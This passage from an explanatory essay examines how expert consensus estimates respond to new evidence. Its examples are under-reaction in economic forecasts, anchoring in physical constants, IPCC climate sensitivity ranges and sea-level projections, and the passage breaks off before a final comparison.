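| Inflation (price index for the whole economy) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Economic growth | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Ten-year interest rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |

The pattern has exceptions. Individuals under-reacted when they forecast unemployment and short-term interest rates, and even the average forecast seems to have over-reacted for federal spending. But in all 22 series the coefficient is higher for the average forecast than for individuals, as one would expect if averaging itself adds to the under-reaction.

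Both results can hold because each forecaster over-reacts to her own information and does not react to what the others know. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters respond to news about 50% more strongly than they should. In the lake example, each expert would then move three-quarters of the way to her reading instead of half. The expert who read 72 would go to 64, although her reading justified moving only to 56. But the average would go only to 55, short of the 59.2 that the 25 readings together support. Over many lakes, a large group of such experts would produce a *β* of about −0.33 for individuals and +0.33 for the average.

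In this example, the group is more accurate because each expert overreacts to new evidence. If they all stopped overreacting, the average would fall back to 50. Better training for individual experts therefore doesn't fix a consensus that moves too slowly, and could make it slower unless the experts also share what they know.

The surveys suggest that forecasters look at different news. For every variable that Bordalo and colleagues studied, in more than half of the quarters, fewer than 80% of the panellists revised in the same direction. Individual over-reaction is harder to establish because careless reporting could produce the same pattern. If a forecaster types 3.4 when she means 3.1, the mistake makes her revision look larger and pushes her forecast above the likely outcome, which the test counts as over-reaction. To address this, Bordalo and colleagues compared errors in the forecast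 for one quarter with revisions to the forecast for a different quarter, and the coefficients remained negative.

Not every study finds that individuals over-react. Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, concludes that individual forecasters smooth out incoming information when they revise and anchor on their own past forecasts. Dovern and colleagues also found smoothing by individuals, with a *b* of 0.20, compared with 0.40 for the average forecast in the same regressions. The studies use different tests and data, so they don't directly contradict one another, but how the typical forecaster handles news is still an open question. The evidence that average forecasts under-react is much stronger. People may also hold on to a number just because someone has published it, a habit that physicists and climate scientists have had to confront in their own fields.

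### Errors that only hindsight can predict

A positive coefficient shows that someone with the whole record can predict the errors, which is easier than predicting them at the time. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, asked whether such regressions could have improved the forecasts using only the data then available. Often they could not. The estimated relations were unstable, and corrections based on them did poorly on later data. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, an article on a working paper with the economist Roman Frydman, describes the same instability in US inflation forecasts between 1970 and 2021. Multiplying the latest inflation revision by 1.2 is therefore not a reliable way to improve a forecast.

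One of the biases that survived Eva and Winkler's checks was in interest rate forecasts. Rates fell for decades, and forecasters kept overestimating them. In the series that Bordalo and colleagues used, the average forecast of the ten-year rate was almost half a percentage point too high.

Even so, the forecasters may have been rational. A forecaster in 1995 could not know whether the fall in rates was permanent, so she had good reason to give some weight to a return to 1980s levels and to reduce that weight only gradually. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, show that forecasters who update correctly, but do not know which model generates the data, can produce all the main anomalies in average forecasts, including errors that are predictable from revisions. Their account also fits the growth forecasts of the US Congressional Budget Office. Like the IEA,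 the office is a single institution with a staff of analysts, so averaging over a survey panel cannot explain the anomalies in its forecasts.

If Farmer and colleagues are right, some of what the tests detect is not strictly under-reaction, because the forecasters revised as far as the evidence warranted at the time. That did not make the forecasts any more accurate for the people using them. The distinction matters for a panel because pooling its members' evidence would correct the averaging problem but would not show the panel which model of the world is true.

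### How much a run of revisions can prove

Economists can estimate these coefficients because they have hundreds of revisions. Most consensus assessments have been revised only a handful of times, and critics often point out that the last three revisions were all in the same direction.

If revisions are unpredictable and equally likely to go up or down, each one after the first has a one in two chance of going the same way as the first. Three revisions in a row will therefore share a direction one time in four, even if experts don't under-react. The chance is one in eight for four revisions, one in 16 for five and one in 32 for six. The IPCC's six full assessments allow at most five revisions of any estimate, so even if all five went the same way, the result would just miss the usual 5% standard of statistical significance.

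Three revisions in a row in the same direction are some evidence that a panel under-reacts. Suppose revisions follow a bell curve and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the figure Dovern and colleagues found for average growth forecasts. Three in a row would then share a direction about 46% of the time, compared with 25% for an efficient panel. Seeing such a run should therefore multiply the odds that the panel under-reacts by about 1.8, so someone who began at even odds should end at about 65%.

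Choosing examples after the fact weakens the case further. If a panel has revised 20 unrelated quantities three times each, about five will have moved in the same direction every time by chance, and a critic who mentions only those five can make any panel look slow.

Studying many quantities together provides more data, but they may all be responding to the same event. Even with 36 countries, Dovern and colleagues left out the forecasts for 2009 growth made in December 2008, when the financial crisis led forecasters everywhere to lower their forecasts. Including that month would have raised the estimated stickiness for rich countries above 1 at a forecast horizon of 13 months, which is impossible under either standard account.

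The one-in-four figure also assumes that upward and downward revisions are equally likely, but they need not be, even when forecasts are efficient. Suppose a dam has a 10% chance of failing in each of the next four years and a 60% chance of surviving all four. An engineer initially puts the chance of failure within the four years at 40%. If the dam survives the first year, the correct figure falls to 33%, then to 25% after the second and 14% after the third. There is a 70% chance that she will revise downwards three times in a row. Her forecasts are still efficient, because each year the likely small fall is balanced by an unlikely jump to 100%. Forecast dates for an event that has not yet happened, such as those in surveys of AI researchers, can repeatedly move later in the same way even if nobody has misread the evidence.

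## How earlier numbers anchor later ones in physics and climate science

Economists who test for under-reaction take the evidence as given and measure how far forecasters moved towards it. But an earlier number can also affect the evidence itself, because researchers who know what answer to expect may recheck, correct or drop results that differ from it. Physics has some of the clearest examples, because its constants do not change and later, much more precise measurements show how far off the earlier ones were.

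### Error bars that were too short

A physical constant is a quantity that, as far as anyone knows, is the same everywhere, such as the speed of light or the charge of the electron. Many calculations depend on the same few constants, so physicists need an agreed set. In 1929 the American physicist Raymond Birge began the practice of "adjustment". As Grégis (2019) explains in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, physicists combine the best measurements available at one time to produce a table of recommended values. Each value has an error bar, which today is usually one standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve and the bars are the right length, the true value lies outside the bar about one time in three, and more than three standard deviations away about one time in 370.

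Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined historical measurements and recommended values to see whether the stated uncertainties had been large enough. They found that the errors were consistently larger than the reported uncertainties implied. Psychologists had found the same overconfidence when they asked people to put ranges around their guesses.

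Henrion and Fischhoff open with two cases. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge using oil drops. Fifteen years later his result turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had relied on a wrong value for the viscosity of air. The second case is a number describing how far certain particles violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate ones differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found an experimental fault that would explain the difference.

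Early measurements can agree with one another and still be wrong, which is worrying because agreement usually reassures people. This also happened with the speed of light. In 1929 Birge recommended 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4, a range that includes the modern value of 299,792. Several new measurements between 1935 and 1941 agreed closely but were too low, and Birge's 1941 table gave 299,776, again give or take 4. The recommended value had become less accurate and was now too low by about four times its stated error. It stayed there until physicists tried microwaves and radar after the Second World War.

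Historians and physicists call this anchoring a bandwagon effect, and it can happen without dishonesty. Suppose maps give a hill's height as 500 metres when it is really 510. A surveyor's equipment has two flaws, one that adds 10 metres and one that subtracts 10, so her first reading is 510. That looks wrong, so she searches for a fault and corrects the flaw that adds 10 metres. Her new reading is 500, which looks right, so she stops searching. Her correction was valid, but it moved her result from the true height to the false one because the other flaw remained. A panel that averaged many such surveys perfectly would still publish 500, and its error bar would shrink with each survey that agreed.

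A shared flaw in the equipment could produce the same clustering, and researchers can rarely tell decades later which cause was responsible. Either way, the measurements are not independent, and a panel that treats them as if they were will be too confident.

Recommended values can also change slowly because the people who set them choose to wait. By 1990 physicists had results that would have cut the uncertainties of the 1986 constants to between a fifth and a seventh of their size. Taylor and Cohen (1990), in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, nevertheless told users to keep the 1986 set until the next full adjustment. Most of the improvement came from a few new measurements, which Taylor and Cohen wanted other laboratories to corroborate first. Equations also link the constants to one another, so changing one value alone would have made the table inconsistent.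 The next set is dated 1998.

### Climate sensitivity since 1979

Estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the best-known number in climate science, stayed the same for longer. This sensitivity is how much the world's average surface temperature would eventually rise if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Nobody can measure it directly, because the climate would take many centuries to settle.

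In July 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days to estimate climate sensitivity, the warming expected from a doubling of atmospheric CO2, as Hansen (2024) recounts in a draft chapter. The committee had results from two climate models, one built by James Hansen's group and the other by Syukuro Manabe's. By Manabe's later account, his model gave about 2°C and Hansen's about 4°C, and Charney allowed half a degree on either side, which produced the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

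| Report | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) | Probability attached to the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | near 3 | none |
| First IPCC assessment, 1990 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 | none |
| Second, 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 | none |
| Third, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | none | likely |
| Fourth, 2007 | 2.0–4.5 | 3 | likely |
| Fifth, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | none | likely |
| Sixth, 2021 | 2.5–4.0 | 3 | likely |

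The upper bound did not change for 42 years, while the lower bound rose by half a degree, fell by half a degree and then rose by a whole degree. These reversals show no sign of under-reaction.

The Fifth Assessment's change looks more like overreaction to new evidence than anchoring. Several studies of the warming observed since the nineteenth century had pointed to a low sensitivity, while other evidence pointed higher. In 2013 the panel lowered the bottom of its range from 2.0°C and gave no best estimate. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, the relevant chapter of the Sixth Assessment, explain why those studies came out too low. They note that clouds reflect more or less sunlight depending on which parts of the ocean warm first, and they expect the pattern of warming to change over the coming decades in a way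 that amplifies it, so the past record understates the eventual response. If they are right, keeping 2.0°C would have put the panel closer to the present estimate.

### A fixed range with changing contents

By the late 1990s, the estimated range for climate sensitivity had stayed the same through several generations of climate models. Van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and colleagues (1998) argued in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* that the range had become an anchor. They said that knowledge of the climate had changed greatly in two decades, and that scientists had kept the old numbers but changed what the numbers meant to fit the new ideas.

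As Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Charney's committee did not say how likely the true value was to lie inside its range. The Fifth Assessment called the same range only likely. A reader who took Charney's figures as outer limits would not have noticed the difference when the figures were repeated in 2013. The best estimate also moved within the range, from 3°C to 2.5°C and back. Up to the Third Assessment, the range was based mainly on the sensitivities of climate models, and from the Fourth onwards it was also based on observed warming and ancient climates.

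Van der Sluijs and colleagues thought the range's stability was also useful, because it helped modellers, researchers on the effects of warming, and policymakers work together even though each group understood the range somewhat differently. They called this arrangement an implicit social contract. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* uses the range as an example of a boundary object, something that different groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it means.

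The range may have stayed the same because the new evidence did not help distinguish a low sensitivity from a high one. Evidence changes the odds between 2°C and 4°C only if it is more probable under one than under the other, and much of the evidence from models did little to separate them. In 1989, for example, researchers at the UK Met Office changed how their model represented clouds, and its sensitivity fell from 5.2°C to 1.9°C. An unbiased panel could see dozens of such results and still have no reason to prefer either end of its range.

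There is also a mathematical reason why the upper bound is hard to lower. Sensitivity is one quantity divided by another:

sensitivity = extra energy trapped by doubled CO₂ ÷ extra energy radiated to space per degree of warming

Forster and colleagues put the top of the fraction at 3.93 watts per square metre. They put the bottom at 1.16 watts per square metre per degree, based on what scientists know about clouds, water vapour, snow and other processes. Dividing the two gives a sensitivity of 3.4°C. Their uncertainty about the bottom number is 0.65 in either direction, but lowering it by that much changes the sensitivity far more than raising it does. At 1.81 the sensitivity is 2.2°C, and at 0.51 it is 7.7°C. Ruling out high sensitivities therefore takes much better evidence than ruling out low ones.

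The reply explains the stable upper bound better than the stable width. If several independent lines of evidence suggest roughly 3°C, together they should give a narrower range than any of them alone. Say three studies each give a 66% range of 2 to 4°C, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the errors are independent, the combined range is 2.4 to 3.6°C. If half of the variance in each study's error comes from a shared source, it is 2.2 to 3.8°C. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves had published a formal combination of this kind in 2006, but IPCC authors continued to combine the evidence by judgement. They had some reason to, since nobody had settled how much the lines of evidence depended on one another.

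Rounding also hid small changes. The IPCC gives climate sensitivity to the nearest half degree, so evidence that justified raising a bound from 1.5 to 1.7°C would not have changed the published figure. Anchoring probably helped keep the range so wide for so long, but there is little evidence that it kept the central estimate wrong.

### How the range narrowed

Sherwood and colleagues began work under the World Climate Research Programme after a 2015 workshop in Germany. The 25 authors included specialists in each kind of evidence, because few scientists fully understand more than one or two kinds.

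They used three lines of evidence. First, they added up the effects of individual processes, such as changes in low cloud over warm seas, using satellite observations and detailed models. Second, they compared warming since the nineteenth century with the energy that greenhouse gases had trapped and pollution had reflected. Third, they used ancient climates, mainly the last ice age, when the air contained less carbon dioxide and the world was colder.

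They then applied Bayes' rule. For each possible sensitivity, they estimated how probable each of the three lines of evidence would be if that value were true, and multiplied the probabilities. A sensitivity of 1.5°C came out as unlikely because the cloud observations, the recent warming and the ice-age record would all have to be misleading at once. Very high values fit the recent warming fairly well, since pollution may have masked part of it, but they fit the ice-age record badly because they imply more cooling than occurred. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the lines are independent, so the researchers looked for errors that could affect more than one line and tested how much the result depended on them. They also recalculated the range leaving out each line in turn.

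Their main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. Under the tests it stayed between 2.3 and 4.5°C.

The paper could easily have come too late for the Sixth Assessment, because the journal accepted it on 24 June 2020, 19 days after outside experts had sent their last comments on the draft. But four of the paper's authors, including Piers Forster, were also among the 12 lead authors of the IPCC chapter, which helps to explain how quickly the IPCC took up the result. Because of this overlap, the agreement between the paper and the chapter is only weak confirmation that either is right.

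Forster and colleagues made their own assessment and added a fourth line of evidence, emergent constraints. Researchers using this method look across many models for a link between climate sensitivity and something observable, such as recent warming, and then use the observed value to narrow the sensitivity range.

| Line of evidence | Central value (°C) | Likely (°C) | Very likely (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
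| Processes | 3.4 | 2.5–5.1 | 2.1–7.7 |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | 2.5–3.5 | above 2.2 | above 1.8 |
| Ancient climates | 3.3–3.4 | below 4.5 | above 1.5 |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3 | not given | 1.5–5.0 |
| Combined | 3 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.0–5.0 |

The very likely range was settled first. The likely range was then set partly by arithmetic, with each bound about halfway between the best estimate and the corresponding end of the very likely range. It spans 1.5°C, half the width of the Fifth Assessment's likely range.

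Nicholas Lewis, who had found the errors in the 2018 ocean-heat study, disputes the calculation. In 2022 he reworked the evidence used by Sherwood and colleagues, with different statistical methods and some newer data, and got a central estimate of about 2.2°C. Lewis (2025) returned to the argument in a comment on an article by Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest. Sherwood replied that the comment contained little that was new and asked Lewis to show how much each of his changes had affected the result. That is a sensible request, because the two analyses used much the same evidence but their estimates differ by almost a degree, and a breakdown would show which choices account for the gap.

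### The models that warmed too fast

While this work was under way, modelling centres were running a new generation of climate models for the Sixth Assessment. Many were more sensitive than their predecessors, and some had a climate sensitivity above 5°C. In some models, sensitivity rose because the modellers had corrected known errors in how they simulated clouds that contain both ice and liquid water, and the corrected clouds amplified the warming.

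Forster and colleagues were the first in an IPCC assessment not to count the models' sensitivities as a line of evidence. Their main reason was double counting, since all four lines of evidence already used models in some way. They also noted that modelling centres share computer code, so 40 models do not provide 40 independent estimates. Decades of development had not narrowed the range of the models' sensitivities, which was wider in the new generation than in the one before. Sherwood and colleagues could move the estimate when more model runs had not because they had better observations of clouds, an explanation for the low results from recent warming, and a method for combining evidence.

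Forster and colleagues tested the models against observations, because leaving out the models' sensitivities does not show that the fast-warming ones are wrong. Both very sensitive and very insensitive models could match the warming since the nineteenth century, probably because strong cooling from pollution can hide a high sensitivity. Pollution has less influence on the comparison after 1975, and in that period models with sensitivities above 5°C generally warmed more than the real world. The few of these models that had simulated the ice age and two warm periods in the distant past also failed to match the temperatures reconstructed for those periods. The one insensitive model tested on ancient climates did poorly too.

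The report therefore based its temperature projections on simpler models, adjusted to fit the assessed sensitivity. This gave the fast-warming models less influence than a plain average would have. Forster and colleagues did not rule out any model because of its sensitivity alone, and they kept the most sensitive ones as examples of what an unlikely but severe outcome might look like.

The tests of the models were fair, although a critic could say that the experts repeated the surveyor's mistake by looking for faults in models because they disagreed with the accepted 3°C. The tests used measurements instead of agreement with 3°C, and they counted against insensitive models as well as sensitive ones. Forster and colleagues describe a hazard similar to the surveyor's mistake that arises before publication, when modelling groups may retune or discard a model that gives outlying results and may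 change its sensitivity without meaning to. The tests' weakest point is the comparison since 1975, because, as the authors concede, a temporary pattern of ocean temperatures may have held back warming in those years and made the insensitive models look better than they are.

### Evidence since the Sixth Assessment

New satellite evidence suggests that the lower part of the climate sensitivity range is less likely. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (*Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models*, 2025) used measurements from 2001 to 2023 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off. Both increased strongly, but models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C showed only weak trends in both, and the mismatch extended to models with sensitivities up to 2.93°C. For a model at 2.5°C to match the trend in absorbed sunlight, the effect of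 cleaner air would have to be at least 50% stronger than they estimated. The researchers later wrote in the Frontiers Planet Prize's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models* that several highly sensitive models did well.

However, absorbed sunlight has increased more per degree of warming in the satellite data than in any of the models, so all of them may be missing something, though not necessarily a higher sensitivity. Seiji Yukimoto, a climate scientist who led another study of the mismatch, told Live Science (*Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*) that models may not fully capture how clouds respond to changes in airborne particles. Bimpiri and colleagues (2026) also found that most models underestimate the trend in the energy imbalance, but that models of moderate sensitivity best match its size.

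Researchers have used evidence from ancient climates to argue for both a higher and a lower upper bound on climate sensitivity. New reconstructions suggest that the Pliocene, a warm epoch about three million years ago with roughly today's level of carbon dioxide, was a degree warmer than scientists had thought. Without correction, that implies a sensitivity of 4.8°C, the figure Hansen and colleagues reached in 2023 from the ice ages. In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) accept that the Pliocene was warmer but not that sensitivity is this high. Smaller ice sheets and different land surfaces warmed the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic in particular, and in five atmospheric models this pattern reduced low cloud and amplified the warming. Today's carbon dioxide would not have the same effect. After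 correcting for this and for a similar effect in the last ice age, they estimate 2.8°C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.4°C.

Their best estimate is a value that Myhre and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with the satellite data, so at least one of the studies is probably missing something. Both also depend on models, one to link sensitivity to the satellite trends and the other to estimate the effect of ocean patterns. Until someone resolves the conflict, the case for leaving the central estimate near 3°C is stronger than the case for moving it towards the newest result.

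The record warmth of 2023 and 2024 has not settled the matter either. In *Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity and Recent Record-Breaking Warm Years* (2026), Boardman, Clarke and colleagues added those years to an established method for estimating the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. They got about 1.8°C, the same as the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. In a published review, one reviewer objected that the draft treated the IPCC figure "as if that was some gold standard or independent estimate". The IPCC had also relied partly on emergent constraints from observed warming, so some of the agreement comes from using the same method on mostly the same data.

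## Sea level and the cost of leaving out a poorly understood process

For climate sensitivity, the IPCC had several kinds of evidence to combine. For the flow of the polar ice sheets into the ocean, which is one part of sea-level rise, the Fourth Assessment Report had little besides models that new observations had just discredited. It left future changes in that flow out of its main projection. The top of its range, published in 2007, was 0.59 metres by 2100, lower than in any other IPCC assessment.

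### Why ice flow is hard to model

The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because ice and water move from the land into the ocean. The ice comes from mountain glaciers and from the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. People also add a little water by pumping it from the ground and hold some back behind dams.

An ice sheet can lose ice at its surface, where it melts, and at its edge, where ice that has flowed down to the coast melts or breaks off into the sea. Surface melting depends mostly on air temperature, and snowfall offsets it, so modellers can estimate the balance reasonably well. The speed of the flow depends on conditions that are hard to observe, such as how slippery the rock is beneath a kilometre or more of ice. It also depends on how warm the seawater is under the floating ice shelves that hold back the glaciers.

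The West Antarctic ice sheet worries glaciologists most because much of it rests on rock below sea level, and in many places the rock slopes downwards inland. If warm seawater melts the edge back, the new edge stands in deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster, so the edge may keep retreating. Glaciologists call this marine ice-sheet instability. Brysse and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, put the sea-level rise from the ice sheet's rapid disintegration at 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. Scientists had always doubted the results of whole-ice-sheet models for periods shorter than tens of thousands of years.

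In the early assessments, ice-sheet loss hardly seemed to matter for the 21st century. The First Assessment assumed that the big ice sheets would stay stable, and the Third considered major losses from West Antarctica very unlikely before 2100. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) collects the IPCC's figures along with those of dozens of other studies.

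| Assessment | Rise by about 2100, all scenarios (m) | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | 0.31–1.10 | extremes |
| Second, 1995 | 0.13–0.94 | extremes |
| Third, 2001 | 0.09–0.88 | extremes |
| Fourth, 2007 | 0.18–0.59 | 5th to 95th percentile |
| Fifth, 2013 | 0.26–0.82 | likely range |

The upper end of the projected range fell three times in a row and then rose. The fall in 1995 came mainly from lower projections of warming. Part of the fall in 2007 came from redefining the range to run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out the extremes.

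Other researchers' estimates also narrowed and then widened. Among studies that gave a range, the upper estimates ran from 1.3 to 1.8 metres in the 1980s, from 0.6 to 0.9 by 2007, and from 0.5 to 2.5 after 2013. Garner and colleagues suspect the narrowing was premature, because it came just before scientists saw the ice sheets start to change. They suggest it may be "negative learning", in which new technical information leads scientists away from the right answer for a time.

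### The decision of 2007

In the decade before the Fourth Assessment, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changed much faster than the models had simulated. Some experts thought this was a passing fluctuation, but many others reconsidered their view of the ice sheet's future. Brysse and colleagues, drawing on interviews and documents, describe at least four ways in which the IPCC's authors could have responded:

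- use the ice-sheet models anyway and explain their faults
- estimate the flow by several simpler methods and publish all the results, with a discussion of how credible each one was
- leave out future changes in the flow and call the result a probable lower bound
- leave out future changes in the flow, publish the result as a range, and explain the omission in words

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report published a range for sea level rise and explained what it left out. The range combined the expansion of seawater, the melting of glaciers and of the ice sheets' surfaces, and a small allowance for ice flow continuing at its recent rate. The table in the Summary for Policymakers labelled it a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text, but not the table, added that the upper end would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher if the flow increased in proportion to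 warming.

Several of the authors later called the decision the best judgement possible with the information they had. The simpler methods were new, and journals had not yet accepted the papers that used them. The authors also disagreed about the ice sheet. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) studied the decision through interviews and drafts in *The rapid disintegration of projections*. In a passage that Curry (2012) reproduces in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, they concede that the authors may have been right not to force a consensus where none existed.

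Critics within climate science objected that the IPCC's sea level team had given too little weight to research not based on models and had understated the likely rise. The team had seen some of the new methods and results, even though the papers missed the cutoff. Other IPCC teams had published numbers despite disagreement. The team that assessed climate sensitivity showed the full spread of estimates, and Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence in that range.

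The Third Assessment had included an upper bound for how fast West Antarctica might lose ice after 2100, but the Fourth gave no estimate for any period. New evidence was the main reason, though O'Reilly and colleagues think the IPCC's new writing teams and chapter structure also made agreement harder. Judith Curry, a climate scientist and frequent critic of the IPCC, faults the Third Assessment for overconfidence and the Fourth for not clearly explaining what had changed. She would have published every plausible estimate with a rough indication of how likely it was.

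There was good reason not to invent a probability for a process that could not be modelled. The presentation is harder to defend, because many readers remembered 0.59 metres and forgot the caveat. Calling the figures a probable lower bound would have required no new science, and it would have warned readers that the omitted process was more likely to raise the total than to lower it.

### What moved the numbers after 2007

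Projections from later reports can be compared only if they use the same emissions scenario and baseline. The IPCC published a special report on the ocean and ice in 2019, between the Fifth and Sixth Assessments. In the table below, the 2013 and 2019 figures are 3 centimetres lower than published, to convert them to the Sixth Assessment's baseline of 1995–2014. Each entry gives the central estimate, then the likely range.

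| Report | Low emissions, rise by 2100 (m) | Very high emissions, rise by 2100 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Assessment, 2007 | 0.18–0.38 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Fifth Assessment, 2013 | 0.41 (0.25–0.58) | 0.71 (0.49–0.95) |
| Ocean and ice report, 2019 | 0.40 (0.26–0.56) | 0.81 (0.58–1.07) |
| Sixth Assessment, 2021 | 0.44 (0.32–0.62) | 0.77 (0.63–1.01) |

The 2007 row is only roughly comparable because it uses older scenarios, gives no central estimate, and runs from the 1980s and 1990s to the 2090s. The earlier start adds a few centimetres to the rise and the earlier end subtracts a few, so the two largely cancel.

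The large increase in projected sea-level rise came in 2013, and Garner and colleagues attribute it mainly to the inclusion of faster ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica. But the Fifth Assessment's likely range for the Antarctic part was only −2 to 18.5 centimetres, with a midpoint of about 8 centimetres, while the midpoint for total rise under very high emissions increased by about 30 centimetres. Greenland's flow explains some of the difference. Newer estimates of the other contributions presumably explain much of the rest, so the revision reflected better evidence about processes already counted as well as the added process.

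The Fifth Assessment also defined its range differently. It described the span that held 90% of its model results as only "likely", to allow for faults that all the models might share. It warned that a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level could add several tenths of a metre more.

The 2019 revision is easier to interpret because it changed only the estimate of Antarctic ice flow. *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) explains that newer models let the flow depend on emissions, which the Fifth Assessment had not done. The central estimate therefore rose by 10 centimetres under very high emissions and fell slightly under low ones. The increase may have been too large, because two of the model studies left out the extra snow that a warmer Antarctica should receive, which would offset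 part of the ice loss.

The 2021 assessment used different Antarctic models and combined them in a different way, and the central estimate under very high emissions fell by 4 centimetres. It had two sets of Antarctic results and no agreed way to choose between them, so it used the outer limits of both. Likely ranges of 5 to 20 centimetres and 10 to 35, for example, would become 5 to 35. This widened the range for Antarctica. The ranges for glaciers and, under very high emissions, for Greenland became narrower, partly because the new assessment of climate sensitivity had narrowed the range of future temperatures. Overall, the bottom of the likely range was 14 centimetres higher than in 2013 and the top was 6 centimetres higher.

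Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer and long-standing critic of the IPCC's caution on sea level, wrote on the blog RealClimate in 2021 that the projections had increased with each of the last three reports, and that the IPCC had to correct itself upwards "again and again". He is right about the jump after 2007, which he puts at about 60%, but the later record fits his claim less well. On a common baseline, the central estimate under very high emissions rose and then fell, while the low-emissions estimate barely moved. The IPCC had also lowered its projections three times between 1990 and 2007.

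### The ice-cliff hypothesis

In 2016 the ice-sheet modellers Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a much higher estimate. In *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science*, Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2025) use the estimate's history to argue that planners should not act on a striking new result until other scientists have tested it.

DeConto and Pollard wanted to explain why the sea stood 5 to 20 metres higher about three million years ago, when the world was up to 3°C warmer than now. They proposed that warm air melts the top of floating ice shelves, and the meltwater runs into cracks and splits the shelves apart. The tall ice cliffs left at the water's edge then collapse under their own weight, exposing more cliffs behind them. With this process in their model, Antarctica alone added more than a metre to sea level by 2100 under high emissions, and more than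 15 metres by 2500. When the air stayed too cool to break up the shelves, West Antarctica lost ice less than a tenth as fast.

The argument depended on three assumptions: that nothing else could explain the ancient sea levels, that the model represented the collapse of cliffs accurately, and that ice shelves could break up before 2100. Scientists soon questioned all three. Nobody had observed the process on a present-day Antarctic ice shelf, so DeConto and Pollard had little evidence for how fast to make the cliffs collapse. In 2019 another team showed that other processes could account for an ancient rise of up to 15 metres. In 2021 DeConto and colleagues revised the air temperatures in their model, which delayed the break-up of the shelves and cut Antarctica's contribution by 2100 to half a metre or less. In 2024 researchers put a more physically based description of cliffs into three ice-sheet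 models and found that the ice thinned as it sped up, which tended to stabilise the cliffs.

Roderik van de Wal and colleagues added up the highest physically plausible contributions by 2100 with 5°C of warming:

0.36 (expansion) + 0.27 (glaciers) + 0.29 (Greenland) + 0.59 (Antarctica) + 0.04 (water on land) = 1.55 metres

This total assumes that every contribution reaches its high end together. If they vary independently, the figure is 1.27 metres.

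By then, planners had already used the 2016 result. A report for Boston, written within months of the paper, gave 3.2 metres as the maximum possible local rise by 2100. California's high-end figure rose from 1.4 metres in its 2013 guidance to 3.1 in 2018, then fell to 2.0 in 2024. The state had told planners to use the 2018 figure for anything whose failure would seriously endanger public health or safety. Lipscomb and colleagues think a consistent standard of evidence would have raised the figure only from 1.4 to about 1.5 metres over those years. Britain's Met Office mentioned the hypothesis in 2018 but kept the high-end projections it had adopted in 2009. New Zealand's high-end scenario for the global rise increased only from 1.05 to 1.1 metres between 2017 and 2024.

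Waiting had merit here, although the question is still open. Lipscomb and colleagues see an emerging consensus that the sea will not rise more than 1.5 metres by 2100, but they have only medium confidence in it and rely heavily on two recent studies. One of the three authors, David Behar, works for San Francisco's water utility, which has an interest in stable projections. West Antarctica also remains vulnerable to marine ice-sheet instability in the longer term.

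The IPCC's 2007 report left faster ice flow out of its main projections, and its 2019 report left out collapsing ice cliffs. Scientists had already observed the ice speeding up by 2007, but the evidence for ice cliff collapse in 2019 came mostly from a model built to explain the distant past. Waiting for better evidence was therefore more reasonable in 2019.

### A storyline outside the likely range

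The Sixth Assessment excluded poorly understood ice-sheet processes from its likely range but included them in a second set of projections, labelled low confidence. These projections drew on modelling of the collapse of ice cliffs and a survey of experts' estimates of how much ice the sheets might lose. The report presented the upper end as a storyline, which describes how events could unfold without assigning them a probability. Under very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes".

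Deep uncertainty means experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. A likely range expresses a probability, so it cannot account for a deeply uncertain process. The assessment gave ice cliff collapse a low confidence rating because there was no accepted theory of how it works and little evidence that it had ever happened. It gave the expert survey the same rating because nobody knew how many of the experts had allowed for such processes in their answers.

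Under very high emissions, the two sets differ as follows:

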